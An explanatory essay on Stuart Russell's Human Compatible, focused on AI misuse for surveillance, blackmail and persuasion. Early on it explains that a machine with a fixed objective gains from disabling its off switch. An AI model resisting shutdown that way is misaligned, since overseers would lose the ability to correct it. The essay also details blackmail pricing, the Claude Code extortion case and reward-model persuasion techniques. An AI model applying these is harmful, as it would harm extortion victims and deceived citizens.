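# Misuse, Surveillance and Behaviour Control in Stuart Russell's Human Compatible (2019)

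## What does the book propose, and where does it discuss misuse?

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book for general readers about how people might keep control of machines more capable than they are. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. The final section of its first edition, in 1995, discussed what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell says that section reached no firm conclusions (p. 2). *Human Compatible*, which Viking published in October 2019, addresses the same question at much greater length.

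The book has three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 explain what intelligence is, in people and in machines, and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover what could go wrong. In chapters 7 to 10, Russell proposes a different way of building AI and discusses its difficulties. Most of the book concerns loss of control, meaning harm that occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, gets one chapter and a few pages elsewhere. The two problems need different remedies, because a machine that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is less likely to escape human control but may do more harm if its user intends harm.

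### The standard model and King Midas

Russell argues that nearly all AI is built by writing down an objective and making a machine that looks for whatever actions best achieve it. He calls this the standard model (pp. 9–11) and finds it in other fields too, where control engineers minimise a cost, economists maximise utility and statisticians minimise a loss. The clearest example within AI is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A person chooses a reward, and the system learns whatever behaviour earns the most of it. The method works very well on closed problems. In *If We Succeed*, an essay that restates the book's argument, Russell (2022) credits it with handling Go, a game with about 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

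Russell argues that an objective is easy to state completely on a Go board but not in the world at large. He calls this the King Midas problem (p. 137), after the king who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and found out too late that this included his food and his family. The warning goes back to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who watched an early checkers program outplay its creator and wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In Russell's own example (p. 138), a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The objective was good but left out something people care about, and a machine that optimises hard will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme.

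A wrong objective hardly matters in a weak machine, since someone can switch it off and correct the objective. A capable machine has a reason to prevent that, because almost any fixed goal is easier to achieve if nobody can turn the machine off. As Russell puts it on page 141, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine therefore gains from disabling its off switch, even though no engineer gave it an instinct for survival.

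Rodney Brooks, a well-known roboticist, finds this implausible. He says a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell answers in chapter 6 (p. 168) that it might understand perfectly well. A machine can predict that people will be upset without having an objective that takes this into account, because the standard model supplies only the objective that someone wrote down. The logic seems right, but it shows what a machine with a fixed objective could do and leaves open how often engineers would build one that single-minded.

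### A machine that does not know what you want

Russell's alternative begins with three principles, which he offers as guidance for designers and not as laws for a machine to obey (pp. 172–173):

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

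Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about in how the future goes. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead; your preference is whichever you would choose. The machine does not adopt these preferences as its own. A robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he sometimes wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself (p. 193).

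Russell turns the principles into mathematics with the assistance game, a design in which the machine's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it does not know and must learn from what the person does. Harriet the human and Robbie the robot receive the same payoff, but only Harriet knows what it depends on. She knows that Robbie is watching, so she can use her actions to tell him about her preferences. In one small example (pp. 194–196), she values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie there, she makes one of each, worth $1.00. He infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50. Had she made two staples, he would have made 90 more, worth $49.50, so she gains overall by giving up ten cents to inform him.

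The same set-up yields the result for which the design is best known, which concerns the off switch (pp. 196–199). Suppose Robbie could book Harriet into an expensive hotel. He is unsure what it is worth to her once she has paid for it: any value from −40 to +60 is equally likely, so the average is +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If those were the only choices Robbie would book. But he can also explain his plan and give Harriet the chance to switch him off. There is a 40 per cent chance that the hotel is worth less than nothing to her, in which case she stops him and the result is 0. In the other 60 per cent of cases she lets him go ahead, and the hotel is then worth +30 on average. So waiting is worth

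0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18,

against +10 for booking at once. The missing 8 points are the bad hotels. Booking without asking carries a 40 per cent chance of a stay that averages −20, and Harriet's veto removes it.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If *U* is the unknown value of the plan and Robbie decides on his own, he can expect the larger of zero and the average of *U*. If he waits for Harriet, he can expect the average of "*U* or zero, whichever is larger", which is never less. The two are equal only when Robbie is already sure which way Harriet would decide. His uncertainty therefore gives him a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot certain of its objective has no such reason, because it has nothing to learn from her.

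The result also depends on Harriet. If she sometimes presses the switch by mistake, her veto is worth less, and Russell accepts that a self-driving car should not let a two-year-old passenger turn it off on the freeway (p. 200). He describes a worse case a page later. If Robbie's starting assumptions rule out Harriet's real preferences, he can never learn them, and he may become confident of something false and stop deferring to her. Every number in the hotel example is also a value to Harriet, so nobody else's interests are counted. That is harmless for a hotel booking but matters much more if Harriet wants to hurt someone, a problem Russell takes up in chapter 9.

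For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method barely helped. The researchers' new method first learns to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then searches ahead for useful actions. In simulation, this assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that learned by imitating an expert helper built about 3 per cent. Real players placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant's help, and rated its helpfulness 3.1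 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. In a footnote, the researchers warn of a risk like those in Russell's book. They had also tried rewarding the standard method's assistant only for its own blocks, and such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the person building so that it could do the work instead. The Minecraft experiment goes well beyond the paperclip example, but the goal is always a small house of blocks and the player always wants that house built. The researchers did not compare their assistant with one that had been through the full training used for chatbots, and they describe applying the method to language models only as future work.

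### Where misuse comes in

The first harm Russell describes at any length (pages 8 and 9) comes from the algorithms that social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The companies typically set these algorithms to maximise the chance of a click. Russell argues that an algorithm can do this better by changing people's tastes than by learning them, because it is easier to predict what users with more predictable tastes will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. This is reinforcement learning that acts on the user's mind. He blames it for the resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracies, and mentions only in passing that some humans helped. That is a lot to attribute to one mechanism, and the passage supports it with reasoning but no measurements. The example is also closer to a King Midas problem than to misuse, because the harm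 came from the companies getting the clicks they asked for. It is still relevant to misuse because a propagandist could use the same mechanism.

Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI" (pp. 103–131), covers deliberate harm. Russell opens it by saying that ill-intentioned people were finding new misuses so quickly that the chapter would probably be outdated before it reached print, and he asks readers to treat it as a call to act. He returns to misuse in chapter 9, where he considers a machine that counts only its owner's preferences ("Loyal AI," pp. 215–217), and in a short section of chapter 10, where he considers a Dr. Evil who ignores the safe design ("Misuse," pp. 253–254).

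Chapter 4 starts with surveillance (pp. 103–104), goes on to ways of steering behaviour, including blackmail, propaganda and state schemes of reward and punishment (pp. 104–107), and then proposes a right to live in a largely true information environment (pp. 107–110). It then covers autonomous weapons, the loss of jobs, and machines in roles that people now fill. Work and human roles take up well over half the pages, and most of what happens in them doesn't require any person, group or state to use AI to harm or dominate others. An employer who replaces a cashier with a machine, for example, means no harm. The chapter's title therefore uses "misuse" more broadly than usual. Russell's 2022 essay lists only cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation and political manipulation as misuses, and treats weapons, inequality and the displacement of people as separate concerns.

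### Weapons, work and human roles

Weapons are the closest of these later topics to misuse proper. The United Nations definition that Russell quotes covers systems that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention" (p. 110). He wants readers to forget the *Terminator* films, because such a weapon needs no consciousness and not much intelligence. It is autonomous in the same way as a chess program, which has the mission of winning and decides for itself which pieces to take. His clearest existing example is the Israeli Harop, which has a ten-foot wingspan and a fifty-pound warhead and can circle for up to six hours looking for a target that fits a description, such as a tank or a radar signal. The next step would be a small drone that hunts people by uniform, skin colour or a particular face. Russell had heard that the Swiss defence department had already built and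 tested one.

Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons is that they are scalable (pp. 112–113). In computing, a process is scalable if you can do a million times more of it just by buying a million times more hardware. Rifles and remotely piloted drones don't scale this way because each needs a person to operate it. Autonomous weapons need no operator, so an attacker can kill a million times as many people by buying a million times as many weapons. Russell therefore classes them as weapons of mass destruction, and in some ways finds them more usable than nuclear ones. They leave property intact, and they can pick out an ethnic group, or the followers of a religion if something visible marks them. Using a nuclear weapon crosses a line that everyone can see, but a campaign with autonomous weapons could grow from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand with no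 obvious point at which to stop it.

Russell adds that the threat of autonomous weapons alone would make them an effective tool for terror and oppression. His argument depends more on removing the need for soldiers than on how intelligent the machines are. A government that relies on soldiers has to find ones who will fire, and some may refuse. Russell does not say this explicitly, but it follows from his account, and it makes the weapons as useful against a government's own population as against a foreign army. Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing a ban since 2014. Over the same years, he notes, several of the countries in those talks, including the United States, China and Russia, were competing to build the weapons.

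Russell says that the question of jobs is really one for economists and that he is not qualified to settle it (p. 113). He offers a thought experiment about house painters (pp. 114–116). With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years, so nobody hires a painter. As brushes widen, the price falls, ordinary people can afford to have their houses painted, and the number of painters grows. With the spray gun, and then a team of a hundred robots under one supervisor, the number falls almost to nothing. The same kind of improvement can therefore create work at one stage and destroy it at another, so past job growth in the first stage is no evidence about what will happen in the second.

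Russell questions the optimists' claim that cash machines explain why the number of American bank tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010. Over the same years the population grew by half and the financial sector more than fourfold, and between 2010 and 2016 about 100,000 tellers lost their jobs. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental work more cheaply than people can. The remaining jobs would be those that people want other people to do, such as teaching, companionship and care, and he says we know far too little about how to do them well.

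This leads into the last part of the chapter, because Russell does not want machines to take those roles too (pp. 124–131). He considers lifelike humanoid robots dishonest because they play on our feelings and may persuade us that there is real intelligence behind the face. He objects more strongly to giving machines authority over individuals. He argues that a person whose parole or loan depends on a program loses standing, even if we say that the program's designers really made the decision, because those designers did not think the individual's circumstances worth weighing. European law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone, but he doubts that it will achieve much when leaving the decision to the machine is so much cheaper. He also worries about bias, which he blames mostly on the data rather than ill will, and he points out that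 several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

Russell also fears dependence on systems that nobody fully understands any longer. Airlines first let computers handle flight schedules, then crew assignments and seat bookings, and finally rescheduling after disruptions. In April 2018 a single computer fault delayed or cancelled 15,000 flights in Europe (p. 130). The chapter's last example is a worker in an online retailer's warehouse. She is more productive than her predecessors because robots bring the goods to her, but an algorithm decides where she stands and what she picks up. Russell expects the system to eventually replace her as well.

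## Does AI make it possible to watch everyone?

Chapter 4 begins with surveillance because the methods of control it covers next depend on knowing what people are doing. Russell uses the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, as his comparison (pp. 103–104). Its officers tapped telephones, read letters and hid cameras in flats and hotels. When they found dissidents, they usually set out to destroy them psychologically instead of jailing or killing them. This took so many people that, Russell writes, by some estimates more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. He says the paper files ran to an estimated twenty billion pages, and that processing and acting on so much information began to exceed what any human organisation could manage.

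Russell thinks AI makes it possible to watch everyone. Intelligence agencies have long used simple software that recognises voices and picks out key words, and newer systems increasingly understand what people say and do in speech, text and video. If a regime uses these systems for control, he expects it to be as if every citizen had "their own personal Stasi operative" watching them around the clock.

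Russell also says that companies in relatively free countries collect and sell records of what people buy, what they do online, whom they call, where they work and how healthy they are. Phones and connected cars reveal people's locations, and cameras recognise faces in the street. Software could combine these records into a fairly complete picture of how each person lives, whom they like and how they will vote. Russell says the Stasi will look like amateurs by comparison, but companies cannot use what they learn in the same way as a regime with police and prisons. A company usually wants a sale rather than obedience, holds only some of the records and cannot arrest anyone.

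### How big was the Stasi?

Russell's figures for the Stasi's workforce and files are both much too high. His endnotes (p. 308) cite Wikipedia's article on the Stasi for the workforce and *God's Jury*, Cullen Murphy's 2012 book about the Inquisition, for the files. Historians and archivists who work with the Stasi's own records give far smaller numbers. In *The Lives of Others*, an article about the Stasi's archive, Jedlitschka (2012) counts 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in 1989, when East Germany had 16.4 million people.

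If ten million of those people were of working age, the informants made up about 2 per cent of them, whereas a quarter would have been 2.5 million. The larger number may include people who reported only occasionally. The American journalist John Koehler included them and estimated one informer for every 6.5 citizens, which is also about 2.5 million. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs found only about 620,000 informants over the whole life of the state, some 12,000 of them West Germans.

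Historians disagree about whether even 189,000 is too high. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk put the number at 109,000 in his book *Stasi konkret*, and his figure caused enough controversy to reach the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Drucksache 17/13581*, 2013). He questioned whether two groups belonged in the official count. The first was mostly people who let the Stasi use a flat or house for secret meetings. The second was loyal citizens, many of whom dealt with the Stasi much as any official would.

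The BStU, the office that then held the Stasi's records, checked both groups in its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). About half of the 502 usable files on secret flats and houses had no recruited informant behind them, though the Stasi had probably reclassified most of those before its last count. Of the 144 loyal citizens whose files the office read in the district of Nordhausen, 13 had no reports in their files, 51 had reported only on matters at work, and 43 had also reported on people or events in their free time. The office kept the figure of 189,000 but warned that it is a count of files, and that many informants' files had lain untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods.

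Russell's figure of twenty billion pages for the Stasi's files also looks too high. A fact sheet from the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv lists 111 kilometres of shelves holding about 887 million sheets. Even if every sheet had writing on both sides, that would be fewer than 1.8 billion pages, less than a tenth of Russell's figure. The Stasi originally had more, because its officers shredded and burned files in their last weeks. But for Russell's figure to be right, they would have had to destroy about ten times as much as they left, in the short time before civil rights activists occupied the buildings and stopped them.

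Russell also says that the Stasi kept files on the great majority of East German households. According to Jedlitschka, its central card index covered about six million people, about a million of whom were West Germans. The remaining five million were roughly three in ten East Germans, so most individuals did not have a card. Russell's claim about households could still be right if the cards were spread across enough families.

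### Does the argument survive the correction?

The smaller numbers support Russell's main point. The Stasi had one informant for every 87 people. If a quarter of all adults had been informants, it would already have come close to hearing everyone, and AI would have added less. The Stasi also had one employee for every 180 citizens, against one for every 595 in the Soviet KGB. So even a secret police unusually large for its population missed most of what people said, and the shortage of labour was more severe than Russell thought.

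The correction weakens the comparison's underlying idea that control comes from watching everyone. Jedlitschka argues that the Stasi's power rested on the myth that it was everywhere. People could not tell who was reporting on them, so they behaved as if anyone might be. If he is right, a regime can get much of the obedience it wants from a modest number of watchers and a lot of uncertainty, and complete surveillance would add less than one might expect. The Stasi's information also did not save the state. Hundreds of thousands of people took to the streets in the autumn of 1989, and the government dissolved the Stasi in January 1990. Russell could reply that officers who had processed their information properly would have found the organisers in time. That is a reasonable guess, and the evidence from China discussed below partly supports it.

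### What would it cost to read everything?

A rough calculation shows how much the labour limit has changed. If each person in a country of 16 million, about the size of East Germany, says and writes 10,000 words a day, someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read one person's output. One reader can therefore cover 12 people in an eight-hour day, and covering everyone would take about 1.3 million readers. All 91,000 Stasi employees, doing nothing else, would have covered about 7 per cent of the population.

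Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Ten thousand words come to about 13,000 tokens. Assume a price of $0.07 per million tokens, which is in the range for small, cheap models. The daily bill is then

16,000,000 × 13,000 = 208 billion tokens

208,000 million × $0.07 ≈ $14,600,

or about $15,000. Over a year that comes to $5.3 million, or 33 cents per person. For comparison, the office that looked after the Stasi's files had a budget of about $164 million in 1996, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Spycraft and Soulcraft*. Germany was spending around thirty times as much each year on the old files as it would cost to have a model read everything that a country of that size says and writes.

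The result doesn't depend on exact assumptions. Having the model also write a 200-token note on every person every day, at four times the reading price per token, would add about $900 a day. If people produced ten times as much text and the model cost ten times as much per token, the total would be about $1.5 million a day, or $33 per person per year, which many governments could afford. Under the original assumptions, reading the text of 1.4 billion people would cost about $1.3 million a day.

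Russell makes a similar calculation about books in an endnote to chapter 3 (p. 306). He assumes that a computer needs about 10¹¹ operations to read a page, so a Google processor that performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second could read a million pages a second. At that speed, his figure of twenty billion Stasi pages would take less than six hours to read, and the surviving archive would take about half an hour. He is estimating what the hardware could do in principle, so a calculation based on price is a better guide to what a government would pay.

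### What the price leaves out

The calculation assumes that the text is already in a computer. Before that, someone has to record speech, transcribe it and attach it to the right name. This was the hard part in East Germany, where few kitchens had microphones in them, which is one reason the Stasi needed informants. Now most adults carry a microphone, and a government could get much of what people write by ordering phone and internet companies to hand it over. Encrypted messages are harder to get, because the government needs access to the phone at one end. A determined state could do all of this, but it would cost far more than $15,000 a day.

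Checking the model's mistakes can take many staff. Suppose that on any given day it wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. In a country of 16 million, that is 16,000 people a day. If an officer needs a day to look into each of them, the mistakes alone would occupy more than a sixth of the Stasi's staff. Officers also fail to catch some mistakes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the case of a woman who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 because of a false facial-recognition match. Errors like this will be a problem for a government that has to answer to courts, but one that rules by fear may not mind them much, because people who see the innocent arrested become more careful too.

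Someone also has to act on what the machine finds. The Stasi's preferred methods took a lot of work. Officers had people removed from their jobs and ran undercover campaigns to demoralise them. A model that reads messages only produces a list of names. Russell described the Stasi's limits in terms of both "processing and acting on" information, and automated reading solves only the first half. He goes on to describe ways of automating the second half, including blackmail by machine and state schemes of reward and punishment. Without them, an agency with perfect information could still have too few officers to act on it.

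### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps a government control people comes from China's use of surveillance cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of what local police forces bought. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news reports. They also took 2,997,105 public contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 from a government database, and matched them with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that work on facial recognition. This produced 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province bought a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

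They found that police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places and periods typically differ), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly beforehand, which suggests that the police were mainly reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. The average prefecture bought about 2,100 cameras a quarter, and the total across the data set was roughly 17 million, which gives some idea of how much equipment collection requires.

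Finding out whether the technology works is harder, because police buy it where there is already trouble. A simple comparison could show more protest in places with more AI, even if the AI was suppressing it. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but is outside police control. They combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure then chose the combinations that best predicted unrest, so that the researchers could not pick the ones that suited them. Weather alone predicted little, and the most useful combination was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

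They then looked at whether weather that tends to bring unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition, and found that it did. A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and the same increase in both facial recognition and cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, which fits Russell's account, since a camera without software still needs somebody to watch the footage.

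Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks made no significant difference, so the result is probably not just a sign of well-run, modern local government. Still, in two of the four versions of the main calculation, the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent. Police forces also chose what to buy, whereas nobody controlled the weather, and a force that buys a lot of facial recognition may also be doing other things that discourage protest. The researchers found that neither police hiring nor the career ambitions of local leaders explained the result, but they could not check everything. The unrest data also come from news reports in a country that censors its media, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

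The finding most relevant to Russell's argument is that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying the technology, and a larger share of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI was replacing some of the watching, as Russell expected, but it also created a need for people to analyse what it produced.

Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of their first contract with police in an area with recent unrest, companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the companies were three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on controlling protesters can therefore improve the technology and make it easier to buy elsewhere.

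The researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data also stop before language models became widely available, so they don't test the cheap reading in the calculation above. Noam Yuchtman, one of the four, said in IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that the effect of other kinds of AI, in settings beyond China's local police, was a question for future work. Recognising a face in a crowd is a narrower ability than understanding what someone says at home. The Chinese evidence supports the claim that software can replace watchers and discourage protest, but it doesn't show that a government can follow the private lives of a whole population.

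Other governments have bought similar systems, sometimes for purposes that sound harmless. Uganda's "Intelligent Transport Monitoring System" combines number-plate recognition, dense camera coverage and facial recognition. Human rights organisations and local politicians objected that the authorities could use it to track political opponents and protests as well as traffic and criminals. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which collects cases of people opposing such systems, describes these objections and the United Nations human rights office's assessment of police use of facial recognition to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

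### Companies in freer countries

Russell gives less evidence for his claim about companies. He cites two books from 2019, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Roger McNamee's *Zucked*, and lists the kinds of data that companies hold. Each item on the list is plausible. But he also makes a stronger claim, that software can combine these data to work out how a person lives and votes, and on these pages he does not name a company that has done it.

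*The Fall of an Algorithm* describes a more modest example, a drugstore chain that ran facial recognition in more than 200 shops. Such a chain could recognise people when they came in to buy medicine, but it would need data from many other companies to know where they had been that morning or whom they had phoned. A buyer would need a reason to pay for combining the records. Cheap language models make combining them easier, because they can match messy records that used to need a clerk, and Russell says that companies already sell the data. Nothing in his account rules out a government as the buyer. His two cases could then merge, with companies collecting data for a state that would have struggled to collect it itself.

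People in freer countries have had some success in resisting surveillance. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists two examples. San Francisco became the first city to ban facial recognition in May 2019, after warnings from campaigners and researchers, and consumer groups in São Paulo challenged a system on the city's metro in 2022. These efforts have mostly been aimed at cameras, which people can see, and they do little about purchase or location records that a company already holds. People in these countries can also take complaints to court, as the woman arrested in Detroit did when she sued the police department. Jedlitschka points out that nobody could take the Stasi to court, even though its tapping of telephones and opening of letters ignored rights in East Germany's own constitution.

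## How can AI change what people believe and do?

Information about people gives power over them only to someone who can use it to change what they do. Russell describes two ways to change behaviour (p. 139). The old-fashioned way leaves a person's expectations and objectives alone and changes their circumstances, for example by offering money, pointing a gun or withholding food. The other way changes the expectations and objectives, so that the person does what somebody else wants and believes the choice was their own. A government that wants an opposition supporter to stay at home on election day could threaten to have her sacked if she votes, or it could convince her that the opposition has already lost.

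Russell thinks that changing circumstances is usually expensive and difficult for a computer, but that changing minds is much easier because machines are in contact with people for hours a day, control much of the information they see and supply much of their entertainment. He makes this point in chapter 5, which is about machines that pursue badly chosen goals. In his example, which involves no malice, a machine with the goal of reducing energy consumption persuades people to have fewer children. The distinction also applies to deliberate misuse. Of the methods in chapter 4, blackmail changes the victim's circumstances, while tailored messages, fake videos and armies of bots change what people believe.

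### Automated blackmail

Blackmail is an exception to Russell's view that computers are bad at changing people's circumstances. A blackmailer adds a penalty for refusing, and needs only damaging information and a way to send a message. Russell describes (pp. 104–105) a system that listens to people, reads what they write or watches them until it finds something they shouldn't be doing. It then writes to the victim and extracts as much money as it can, or demands some other action if the purpose is espionage or political control. The system improves through reinforcement learning, and Russell calls money the perfect reward signal for this. A payment is already a number, so nobody has to judge the result, as they would with a chatbot's essay.

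A blackmailer also gains a lot from surveillance. Suppose that each victim would pay up to some limit to keep a secret, and that these limits are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. A blackmailer who knows nothing else about the victims has to ask them all for the same sum. If he asks for *x* dollars, the share who pay is 1 − *x*/10,000, so on average he receives

*x* × (1 − *x*/10,000)

from each victim. This is highest when *x* is $5,000. Half the victims pay, and the average is $2,500. A blackmailer who has read everyone's bank statements and messages can ask each victim for slightly less than their limit. Nearly all of them pay, and the average is about $5,000, so the extra information doubles his income.

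Russell says that early in 2015 he suggested to a computer security expert that blackmail bots might soon be feasible, and the expert laughed and said it was already happening. The first one to get wide publicity, Russell adds, was Delilah, in July 2016. His endnote (p. 308) cites *Have you met Delilah?* by Litan (2016), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, but she describes something much less automatic. In her account, Delilah was a trojan, a malicious program that people install without realising it, in this case from adult and gaming websites. It collected details of the victim's family and workplace, and a plug-in could film the victim through the webcam. The criminals wanted to force employees to work for them from inside their employers' companies, so Delilah was closer to Russell's espionage version than to one that collects money.

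According to Litan, such bots "still require a high level of human involvement" to identify victims worth extorting. Criminals who lacked the skills to manipulate their victims could hire people who had them. Delilah was also full of bugs, and it took so many screenshots that infected computers kept freezing. It automated the spying but left most of the blackmail to people, and nothing in the description resembles reinforcement learning.

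A case from 2025 came much closer to what Russell described. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the language model Claude, reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports at least 17 victims within a month, including healthcare organisations, emergency services and government bodies. Ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files, but according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* (2025), this attacker threatened to publish the sensitive records he or she had stolen. Some ransoms reached half a million dollars.

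Claude even did the job described in the calculation above. Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*, which summarises Anthropic's report, says that the model analysed stolen financial data to set the ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its model is capable and its monitoring works. Even allowing for that, Claude did far more of the work than Delilah did.

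The least supported part of Russell's prediction is that the blackmail system would learn from its attempts. The attacker used a finished commercial model, which does not improve when a customer collects a ransom, and 17 victims would give a system very little to learn from. The researchers in the next section needed more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which messages persuade people. A criminal gang could hardly make that many attempts without attracting the police. A state that already reads its citizens' messages does not face that risk, so automated blackmail that learns may be more useful to a secret police force than to criminals.

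### Messages that learn from their readers

Advertisers and propagandists have tried to change people's beliefs for centuries, and Russell gives two reasons why AI makes a difference (p. 105). First, a system that tracks what someone reads, likes and already knows can tailor a message to have the most effect on that person with the least risk of disbelief. Second, the system can see whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed, and use this feedback to improve later messages.

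The best test of both claims is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a version of which appeared in *Science* later that year. The study covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for nine minutes on average with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. On average across versions of the experiment, the models moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

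Personalisation added very little to the model's persuasiveness, averaging 0.43 points across all methods and never more than one point for any method. The researchers tried giving the model the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, training on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and building a system that used all this information to choose between possible replies.

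This is weaker evidence against Russell than it looks, because a model can adapt to what people reveal about themselves in conversation, even without a profile. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation, whereas someone sending a single message to a stranger has only the profile to go on. A propagandist can also use profiles to decide whom to contact, which the experiment could not measure because it assigned people at random. Still, those who fear that AI will persuade mainly by knowing its target's secrets have to explain why so much personal information made so little difference.

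Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. On models whose weights anyone can download, this increased opinion change by 2.32 points, about five times as much as personalisation did. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. A propagandist could run a model that small without asking any AI company for access. The gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points, possibly because their replies varied less, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

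The feedback in this experiment was also much better than the feedback Russell had in mind, because the researchers asked people what they believed before and after each conversation. A propagandist usually sees only clicks and reading time, and a system that learns from those will produce messages that people open, whether or not they believe them. Data linking what a persuader said to how far opinions moved are therefore valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, keeps most transcripts from its later experiments private, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

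The most effective instruction in the 2025 experiments was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and other psychological persuasion techniques worked less well. However, the models were less accurate when they produced more information. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under the instruction to use facts, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. The false claims themselves did not seem to help, since one model told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive.

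### How AI compares with skilled people

These experiments compared models with one another and with a control group, so they did not show whether a skilled person would have done as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18,978 conversations. They assigned each participant to talk to a person or a leading AI model, without saying which, about one of ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary internet users, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

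The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people, moving opinions by 8.2 points more than the ordinary users, 5.6 more than the tournament winners and 4.6 more than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person. Researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this training, the debaters still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI models.

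The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, it only matched the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Russell expected a system to tailor its messages to avoid disbelief, but the models in these conversations hardly needed to.

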